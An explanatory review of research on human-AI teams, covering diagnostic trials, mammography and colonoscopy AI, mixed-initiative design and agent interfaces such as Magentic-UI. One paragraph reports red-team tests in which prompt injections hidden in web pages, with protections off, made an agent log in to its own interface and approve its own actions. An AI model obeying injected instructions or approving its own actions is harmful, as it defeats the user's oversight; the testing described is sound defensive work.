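For example, suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 cases. Each gives a 90 per cent chance of yes to 50 cases, of which 45 are yes, and a 40 per cent chance to the other 50, of which 20 are yes. Both are calibrated, and each is right 75 times. They agree on 90 cases. On the remaining ten, one gives 90 per cent and the other 40 per cent, and the answer is always no. A rule that follows the more confident partner gets all ten wrong and scores 70, below either partner alone. Averaging the two figures gives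 65 per cent, which is also a yes, so it scores 70 too.

A calibrated partner's forecasts of 90 per cent are right nine times in ten overall. They may be right far less often in the cases where the other partner disagrees, and calibration provides no information about those cases. The exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated partner who gives a probability of 100 per cent is always right, whoever disagrees, but this guarantee does not extend even to 95 per cent. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one partner should decide and the other should override only obvious errors.

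The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible set of cases, but it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails. Combination can work when errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not. Since nobody can ensure that a person and an AI err independently, Peng and colleagues favour learning from records of both partners' predictions and the outcomes. In the example, such records would show that "no" is the better answer whenever the two disagree, and a team that used this rule would score 80.

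The rule that let the AI delegate photographs is not guaranteed to work in general either. It worked because people did well on many of the photographs the AI was unsure about, and Fügener and colleagues could establish this only because they had the correct labels.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Few participants in the reviewed experiments had a chance to learn from such records. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

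Feedback seemed to matter most alongside explanations of the AI's answers. When participants had both, the teams scored a g of 0.30 against the better of the person or the AI alone, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they scored −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). This difference may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people who never learn whether the answer was right can't find out which explanations to distrust.

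None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so something else about the studies with feedback may account for the difference. Fügener and colleagues assigned feedback randomly in an experiment with 289 people. After each photograph, participants in one group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. Their accuracy was 54.4 per cent, against 53.4 per cent without feedback, and both groups delegated about 12 per cent of the photographs. This is compatible with the re-analysis, since the experiment offered no explanations and Berger and colleagues found no clear benefit from feedback without them. But participants in both groups also did far worse than those of 2018, which Fügener and colleagues link to a general decline in crowdworkers' performance during the pandemic. They may have been too inattentive to learn much from any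 feedback.

Berger and colleagues also cite a more basic criticism by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many experiments on AI advice don't give participants the information that even an ideal decision-maker would need to identify the correct response. Where that is true, a team's failure to beat the AI is weak evidence of how well people can judge.

People at work may have more time to learn than participants in a 30-trial session, but the feedback they get is often slower and less clear, as with the analyst's forecast for Portugal.

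### Rare and costly errors

Average accuracy treats every mistake alike, so it may miss the reason for involving a person at all. A reviewer raised this objection to the first version of the study, which covered 25 papers (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). The reviewer argued that people insist on human involvement in bail decisions or radiology because they worry about unusual cases, where an algorithm that is more accurate on average may fail badly. In software, an error rate of 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent can be crippling.

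Suppose a person reviews 1,000 answers from an AI, makes five correct answers wrong and corrects two wrong ones. The team is less accurate than the AI alone. But if each spoiled answer costs €100 and each corrected error would have cost €10,000, the review saves €19,500 before the reviewer's wages.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published version, and recommend measures that weight errors by their expected harm. But the objection also assumes that people catch the rare errors, and most of the experiments in the review don't test this. Bainbridge's account of how badly people monitor a machine that seldom fails is a reason to doubt that they do.

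### Publication bias and newer AI

Journals may be more likely to publish studies in which the team succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the comparisons with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. If the bias existed there, the true average would probably be lower than −0.23. In the comparisons with people alone, less precise results tended to show larger gains, possibly because disappointing results went unpublished. The gain of 0.64 over people alone may therefore be too high.

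A more serious limitation is that the search ended in June 2023, so the review contains few experiments with large language models. Some of the experiments used simple statistical models or researchers pretending to be an AI. The average rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues called a potential sign of progress.

Experiments with generative AI do not continue that rise. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find, read and code studies of such systems. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) against the better of people alone or AI alone. When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

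The figure for synergy comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't measure the AI alone. Only about one in eight of the 451 experiments that compared a team with unaided people also tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers. A model from another developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage, and its decisions matched the agents' in 90 per cent of cases at the first screening and 83 per cent after a full reading. It found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. The pipeline accepts only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of 2026.

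### Dividing the task

The 2024 result also provides little evidence about teams that split a task into parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. Only 3 of the 106 experiments fixed in advance who would do which part. One was the experiment in which people edited AI summaries. In another, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed the AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. The combination was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone. In the third, Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an AI both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify each one. The AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better, and people classified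 the rest. The combination was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone.

The average across the three experiments is 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, and three experiments are too few for a reliable average. In the larger set in *AutoAnalysis*, division of labour is also associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever does better alone, people or AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways from those that don't.

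Dividing a task well also requires knowing who is better at each part. Hemmer and colleagues' AI could learn this from images that people had already classified. A company dividing a market report between an analyst and an agent could check both their past work on import statistics against the correct figures. But it would have no such record for forecasts of demand in a country it has never entered, and would have to rely on the analyst's opinion of her own judgement.

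## Doctors and AI in diagnosis

Hospitals keep large archives of past scans, so researchers can test doctors and AI on the same cases. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

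Over the next ten years, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and average pay had reached $571,000 the year before. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training posts increased by 33 per cent between 2010 and 2025 and practising radiologists by 12 per cent, which only just kept up with the population. Demand grew faster. Caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the demand to AI tools that made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. Young doctors have mostly ignored Hinton's advice. In 2026, US hospitals filled 97.6 per cent of their 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*

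Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's remark, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The advice was bad because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis. The job market is a poor test of that narrower prediction because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Hospitals would therefore need radiologists even if AI read every scan better than they do.

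### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the patient's chest X-ray alone or with the AI's probability for each possible abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use the clinical history.

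The radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most read different patients in each experimental condition, but 68 read the same patients with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how the AI's figures changed individual readings. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad abnormalities, one in the lungs and one in the heart and centre of the chest.

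On that measure, Hinton's narrower prediction holds up fairly well. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, although it dated from 2019 and had no access to the clinical history. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a statistical combination of their estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them.

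The flat average conceals gains and losses. The AI's advice helped when it gave a probability close to zero and did harm when it gave a middling one. Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly with what they knew. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined it with a formula:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's figure)

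The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives a particular figure to patients with the condition than to patients without it. An ideal reasoner would give her own judgement and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, and would calculate the ratio in light of what she had already seen. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

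Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. The AI gives 40 per cent. Because that is well above 20 per cent, it looks like further evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If the two opinions were independent, she should multiply her odds by 2.7 and raise her estimate to 80 per cent. But the AI has probably picked up the same shadow and rated it as less serious, which is a reason to lower her estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues measured, she would raise it to about 65 per cent. Her error is smaller because she gives the AI too little weight, but she has still moved in the wrong direction. On average, the radiologists in the study also moved in the wrong direction when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent.

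Underweighting the AI would do no harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still gains something. But treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own can make readings less accurate. The researchers' model predicted a gain despite this mistake in about a quarter of readings, and in those readings the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In the other three-quarters, the AI increased the average error by 3 to 4 points, which almost exactly cancelled the gain.

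Agarwal and colleagues then worked out whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each case, based on the AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present. When that probability was very low, the AI did better alone than radiologists who could see its figures. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. If a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a missed lung finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take part in up to about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI". The rule resembles the one in Fügener and colleagues' experiment with photographs, in which an AI handed uncertain cases to people.

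The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because it handles one finding at a time, while a patient may have several, and radiologists who know they are getting only the difficult cases may read them differently. It also depends on the mistakes persisting. About 48 per cent of the radiologists improved on average with the AI, and Agarwal and colleagues think training or experience might help the others. They leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI, which can give reasons for its answer as well as a number.

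### Written cases and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work on up to six written cases taken from real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

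The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors given GPT-4 did use it, as every surviving transcript shows. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while more than half of the doctors had used a language model less than once a month or never before the study. Goh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the model's own score came from only three runs through the six cases.

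Even in 2023 the evidence was mixed. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a parallel trial in which 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

A year after the first trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 doctors with a customised version of GPT-4, using the same cases and scoring. A facilitator began each session by showing the doctors how to paste the whole case into the model. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and then saw where the AI agreed and disagreed with them, along with its comments on both opinions.

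The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. The order made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient. When doctors answered first, the researchers told the AI to analyse the case before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggest that those answers influenced it anyway. The AI's agreement with a doctor may therefore not be independent confirmation.

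*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, could each name three diagnoses. Those without AI included the right one 37.2 per cent of the time. Those with AI answered first, then saw a fixed set of suggestions and could revise their answer. Their final answers included the right diagnosis 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

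Before they saw the AI's suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4 per cent of the time, well below the group working alone. Perhaps they put less effort into their first answer because they expected help. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group. The group without AI also had no other reference sources, unlike the doctors in Goh and colleagues' study, and this probably made the AI look more useful.

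Under-reliance was the main problem. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected their answer in only 85 of them. Over-reliance was rare. Wrong suggestions led doctors to abandon only one of 69 answers that had been right at first.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
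| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% (doctor first), 85% (AI first) | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Everett and colleagues give both figures for the AI alone and say its score did not differ significantly from that of doctors using it. The percentages in the last row measure something different from those in the rows above, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

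Training doctors to use AI might reduce under-reliance. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken an AI literacy course scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without one. The gain was much larger than in the American trials, but comparing doctors with and without the model doesn't show how much the course contributed. Training also doesn't reliably protect doctors from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes another trial in which a model's wrong answers still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

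Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors to detect things in images but not to reason about open-ended cases. The later trials contradict the claim about open-ended cases, which is based only on Goh and colleagues' trial. In these later trials, doctors did better with AI than without it, which is augmentation, but they never scored higher than the AI alone, so none of the trials shows synergy.

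Hospitals should be cautious about concluding that they could leave diagnosis to the model, because in all three trials the AI worked from a case that somebody had already prepared. For the cases in Goh and colleagues' trial, clinicians had interviewed and examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and summarised them. The AI's 92 per cent therefore depends on a good deal of human work, including some of the hardest parts of diagnosis.

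### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Sweden's national screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this standard double reading with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned half the women to each method between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

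Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, according to Sánchez's account of the trial. The workload of reading scans fell by 44 per cent. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so the cut implies that only about 12 per cent of mammograms went to a second radiologist. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

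Screening can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. The best check is the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. After follow-up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that 1.55 interval cancers occurred per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent with double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

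Those results matter because a radiologist who knows that the AI has rated a scan as low-risk, and that no colleague will read it, may look less carefully. Sánchez cites laboratory experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. If this happened in MASAI, it did not happen often enough to raise the number of interval cancers.

The single reader also matters. In a retrospective study of the software version used in MASAI, 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening had received a score of 10. The other 12.9 per cent would have been among the scans that only one radiologist reads, and a programme that left those scans to the AI could have missed them.

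MASAI did not test the AI by itself, so it can't show synergy. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of the decision support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, nevertheless takes the small, invasive tumours among the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit.

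Other programmes have kept the AI's judgement separate from the radiologists'. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional double reading, but unlike MASAI's method, it keeps both radiologists on every scan.

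### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can flag suspicious spots as the camera moves. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent.

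A study published in 2025 examined how doctors who had become used to the AI performed without it. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before their hospitals introduced the AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it after it had become routine. That drop of about a fifth is the kind of loss Bainbridge expected in operators who stop practising a skill.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so other differences between the periods, such as healthier patients or busier doctors, may explain the drop in detection. Detection rates vary a great deal for such reasons. Doctors without AI found adenomas in 40.4 per cent of patients in one of the randomised trials and 20.3 per cent in the other. A change of patients could easily produce a drop of 6 points. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further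 research and says that nobody has established how large or lasting the effect is.

If the loss of unaided skill is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without the AI. A hospital that always runs the system might accept some loss in return for finding more adenomas. But the AI can flag only what the camera shows, so doctors who search less thoroughly because they expect a warning could also start to miss more with the AI on. A short trial comparing two groups would not reveal a slow decline.

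### Where the gains came from

MASAI gained by using a fixed rule, instead of a radiologist's judgment, to decide whether each scan needed a second reader. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal would also remove the need for radiologists to combine the AI's opinion with their own, which those in the study did badly. Both rules depend on a long record of past cases showing where the AI can be trusted.

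Doctors who had to combine the AI's opinion with their own tended to benefit when the AI gave them something specific to check. A colonoscopist can look at a spot the AI has flagged, and a kidney specialist can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's test results. A probability of 40 per cent gives a radiologist nothing to check except the X-ray she has already read. An analyst would probably have the same difficulty with an agent that reported 70 per cent confidence in its forecast for Portugal, and would find a list of the three sales figures it had marked as doubtful more useful.

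Goh and colleagues' trial fits this explanation poorly, because their doctors could also check GPT-4's suggestions yet barely improved. Everett and colleagues got better results on the same cases after showing doctors how to give the model the whole case and having the model comment on the doctors' reasoning. But they also used a customised model a year later, with different doctors, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. To settle this, a trial would need to randomly assign doctors to several ways of using the same AI and also score the AI alone.

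## Interfaces that let people plan, steer and interrupt agents

In most of the diagnostic trials, doctors saw an AI's finished answer and decided what to do with it. An agent that works for half an hour gives a person more chances to intervene, such as correcting its plan before it starts, taking over a step halfway through, or stopping it before it spends money. Software designers have argued since the 1990s about how much of this control people want and when a program should act without waiting for a command.

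### Shneiderman, Maes and Horvitz

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab publicly debated whether people should control software directly or delegate tasks to agents. The magazine *interactions* published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which users see the objects they are working on and change them with quick, reversible actions, such as moving a slider to narrow a list of films. He argued that people want software they can predict and control, and that they should remain responsible for what it does. Maes argued that users could no longer do everything by hand because computers had become too complicated and people had too many files and messages. She wanted software agents that would learn a user's habits and act on them unprompted.

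They disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes accepted that an agent can't make up for a bad interface and that users must be able to understand and overrule it. Her email agent, described in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), predicted what the user would do with each message and gave each prediction a confidence level. Users decided how freely the agent acted by setting two confidence thresholds. It acted by itself above the higher one, made a suggestion between the two, and did nothing below the lower one.

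Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out where such thresholds should lie in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz advised designers to allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, to choose a good moment to interrupt, and to make the program easy to start and stop. His test case was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and could fill in the appointment.

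Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Every outcome has a utility U, a number for how good it is for the user. The program should act when the expected utility of acting exceeds that of not acting:

p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted) > p × U(not act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(not act, unwanted)

Asking the user is a third option with its own utilities. In the invented example below, doing nothing still has some value when the user wants the action, because she can do it herself. Asking takes a little of her time whether or not she wants the action.

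| Option | If she wants the action | If she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |

The program should do nothing while 1 − 0.6p is larger than 0.7 + 0.1p, which holds until p reaches 0.43. Above that, it should ask until p reaches 0.78, where p becomes larger than 0.7 + 0.1p and acting becomes the best choice.

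The thresholds depend on the stakes and the user's patience. If the action is a purchase that the user can't cancel, an unwanted one might be worth −4 instead of 0, and the program should then act without asking only if it is more than 96 per cent sure that she wants it. If questions annoy her more, so that asking is worth only 0.7 when she wants the action and 0.5 when she doesn't, asking is never better than both acting and doing nothing. The program should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the action is below 0.625, and act if it is higher.

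LookOut could estimate p, the probability that the user had a particular goal, because it looked for only one goal in one kind of document. An agent that can do almost anything in a browser would need a probability and a set of utilities for each of thousands of possible actions, and its designers rarely have either.

### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype in which a person works with a team of agents that can browse the web, run code and handle files. An agent called the Orchestrator plans the work and assigns each step to another agent or to the user, whom the software treats as a member of the team. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work to explain the system's six ways of involving people.

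She begins with co-planning, in which the person and the agent write and edit a plan together. If her request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then lists the steps in ordinary language, and she corrects the booking link and the pick-up point, either by editing the list or by sending a message. The agents start only when she accepts the plan. A misunderstanding is easy to correct at this stage, whereas agents may spend minutes or hours carrying out the wrong plan. Plans in ordinary language are easy to read, but in this format they can't branch or run two steps at once. A plan written as a computer program could do both, though fewer users would understand it.

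While the agents work, the employee can watch their browser, pause them and take over, for instance to pick a different seat. The agents can also request her help, for instance to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out, or to choose a replacement for a product that has sold out. Mozannar and colleagues replaced Horvitz's calculation with a few sentences of instruction, which tell the Orchestrator to try the other agents before asking her for help. They settled on the wording by using the system informally, since they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

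Magentic-UI asks the employee for approval before the agents pay for the seat. Some actions, such as uploading a file, always need approval, while others, such as scrolling, never do. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether approval is needed. These rules take into account how harmful a mistake could be, but largely leave out how likely the user is to want the action, so the system can interrupt her over something she has just requested.

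Once the agents have finished, she can check the answer by reviewing the actions and screenshots for each step, or by asking questions. She can also save the booking as a plan. A language model turns the record of the session, including her corrections, into steps she can run again or adapt to a similar task. Throughout, she can run other tasks in parallel, such as a summary of new research papers, and an indicator shows when one of them needs her attention. Mozannar and colleagues consider parallel work one of the keys to benefiting from agents that are still worse than people, but add that a person can oversee only a limited number of them.

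### Simulated and real users of Magentic-UI

The researchers tested whether help from a user improves the results by having language models play the user. The agents attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a set of problems that require browsing, reading files or writing code. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. One simulated user ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each question.

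| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a simulated user on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had the written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The large gain from a little help may partly reflect answers that the simulated user supplied itself. It did this when the agents produced no final answer, and the user with the written plan did it in 18 per cent of tasks. If all those answers were right and the agents would have failed on the same questions, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. The researchers had also tuned this user's instructions so that it wouldn't give away solutions, but it still gave them away in up to 6 per cent of the tasks that the agents answered.

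The gain from the stronger simulated user may be due more to the model than to collaboration. With o4-mini running the agents and no user, Magentic-UI answered 42.5 per cent of the questions in GAIA's separate test set, close to the 42.6 per cent it reached with the stronger simulated user. The two sets contain different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but a better model for the agents might have helped as much as a better-informed partner.

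Mozannar and colleagues regard the simulated results as a lower bound on the value of human help, because real users can step in at any time. But this assumes they do so when they should. A simulated user replies at once, never loses track of three tasks, and doesn't get tired of questions. Simulation can't show how much attention a person would need to give, or whether that person would notice a mistake the agents had missed. GAIA's questions also have fixed answers, so the test leaves out users' preferences, which are a common reason to involve people.

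Twelve people with some experience of agents then tried the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They gave the system an average usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five of the twelve agreed that they would like to use it frequently. Their main complaint was that it was slow.

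Participants liked co-planning and often edited the plan to add their own preferences. Half thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, and several objected to approving a new plan right after requesting the change themselves. Participants did want the agent to ask before paying or sending an email. Several also wanted it to ask more about their preferences, such as their budget for a restaurant.

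Participants varied widely in how carefully they checked the answers. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at the results. A third noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. A fourth saw that the agent wasn't taking the aquarium's prices from the official website, and commented, "I'm just gonna trust it." People may leave an error uncorrected even when the interface lets them see it. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether Magentic-UI saved time.

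The researchers also tried 24 attacks, including prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. None succeeded against the normal version, which asks for approval, keeps the agents in an isolated environment and gives them a browser in which the user isn't logged in to anything. When the researchers switched these protections off, injected instructions could make the agent log in to its own interface and approve its own actions, so an approval step protects the user only if the agent can't respond to it for her.

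### Sharing the initiative in Collaborative Gym

In Magentic-UI, the agents take the lead once the user accepts a plan. *Collaborative Gym*, by Yijia Shao and colleagues, has no fixed order of turns, so the agent can edit the work, send a message or wait for the person to continue at any moment. The person and the agent share a workspace, and each is notified when the other changes something. The three tasks are planning a trip, analysing tables of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper.

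The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly the person and the agent shared the initiative. Entropy is 0 when one partner takes every initiative and 1 when each takes half. If the agent takes 90 per cent of the initiatives and the person 10 per cent, the score is about 0.47. An even balance isn't necessarily better, because an agent that asks about every detail would raise the person's share without improving the trip.

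Collaborative Gym tested agents with simulated and real users. When the real users compared joint results with those of a fully autonomous agent, they preferred the work done with the best collaborative agents in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related-work sections. The order is plausible, since a traveller has preferences that an autonomous agent can't look up, while a table of data contains most of what its analysis requires. People may also favour a result they helped to shape, which would inflate all three figures. The comparison was with the agent alone, so it doesn't show whether the person would have done better without the agent.

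Collaboration often went wrong, even though it usually produced the better result. Communication failures occurred in 65 per cent of the sessions with real users, for example when an agent kept working without telling the person what it was doing. Failures of situational awareness, in which the agent lost track of the state of the work or of what the person had already told it, occurred in 40 per cent. An editable plan may prevent some of these failures by giving the person and the agent a shared record of what remains to be done.

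### Which plan edits help

AMBIPOM, a prototype from the company Megagon Labs, displays a plan as a diagram. Each box is a step for one agent, and arrows show which later steps use its results. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AMBIPOM with a simpler version in which users could only edit boxes and arrows by hand or ask the AI to rewrite the whole plan. The full version also let users comment on a selected part of the plan and split or merge steps with the AI's help.

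The 13 participants, all from one industrial research lab, used each version to answer four questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. They started from a plan that could contain errors, repaired it and ran it.

| Measure | Basic edits | With the additional edits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
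| Minutes per question | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Editing actions | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The additional editing features made the work feel easier but didn't improve it. With them, 33 of 52 answers were correct, compared with 37 of 52 without them, a difference too small to show that the features did harm. Among the new features, splitting and merging were associated with better plans than commenting on a selected part. But participants chose which feature to use, so they may have written comments mainly when a plan was harder to repair.

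Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method, though people still used it for small fixes. They worried that asking for a rewrite of the whole plan would spoil the parts that already worked, and one person compared it to "rolling a dice".

A separate test on 1,150 deliberately damaged plans suggests that this fear was exaggerated. When GPT-4o rewrote a whole plan, it left at least 97 per cent of the other steps unchanged on average for every type of repair. On arithmetic problems, fully rewritten plans gave the right answer 84 per cent of the time, against 54.5 per cent for plans in which GPT-4o revised only a selected part. When the plan lacked a step, full rewrites scored 86 per cent and partial ones 12.8 per cent.

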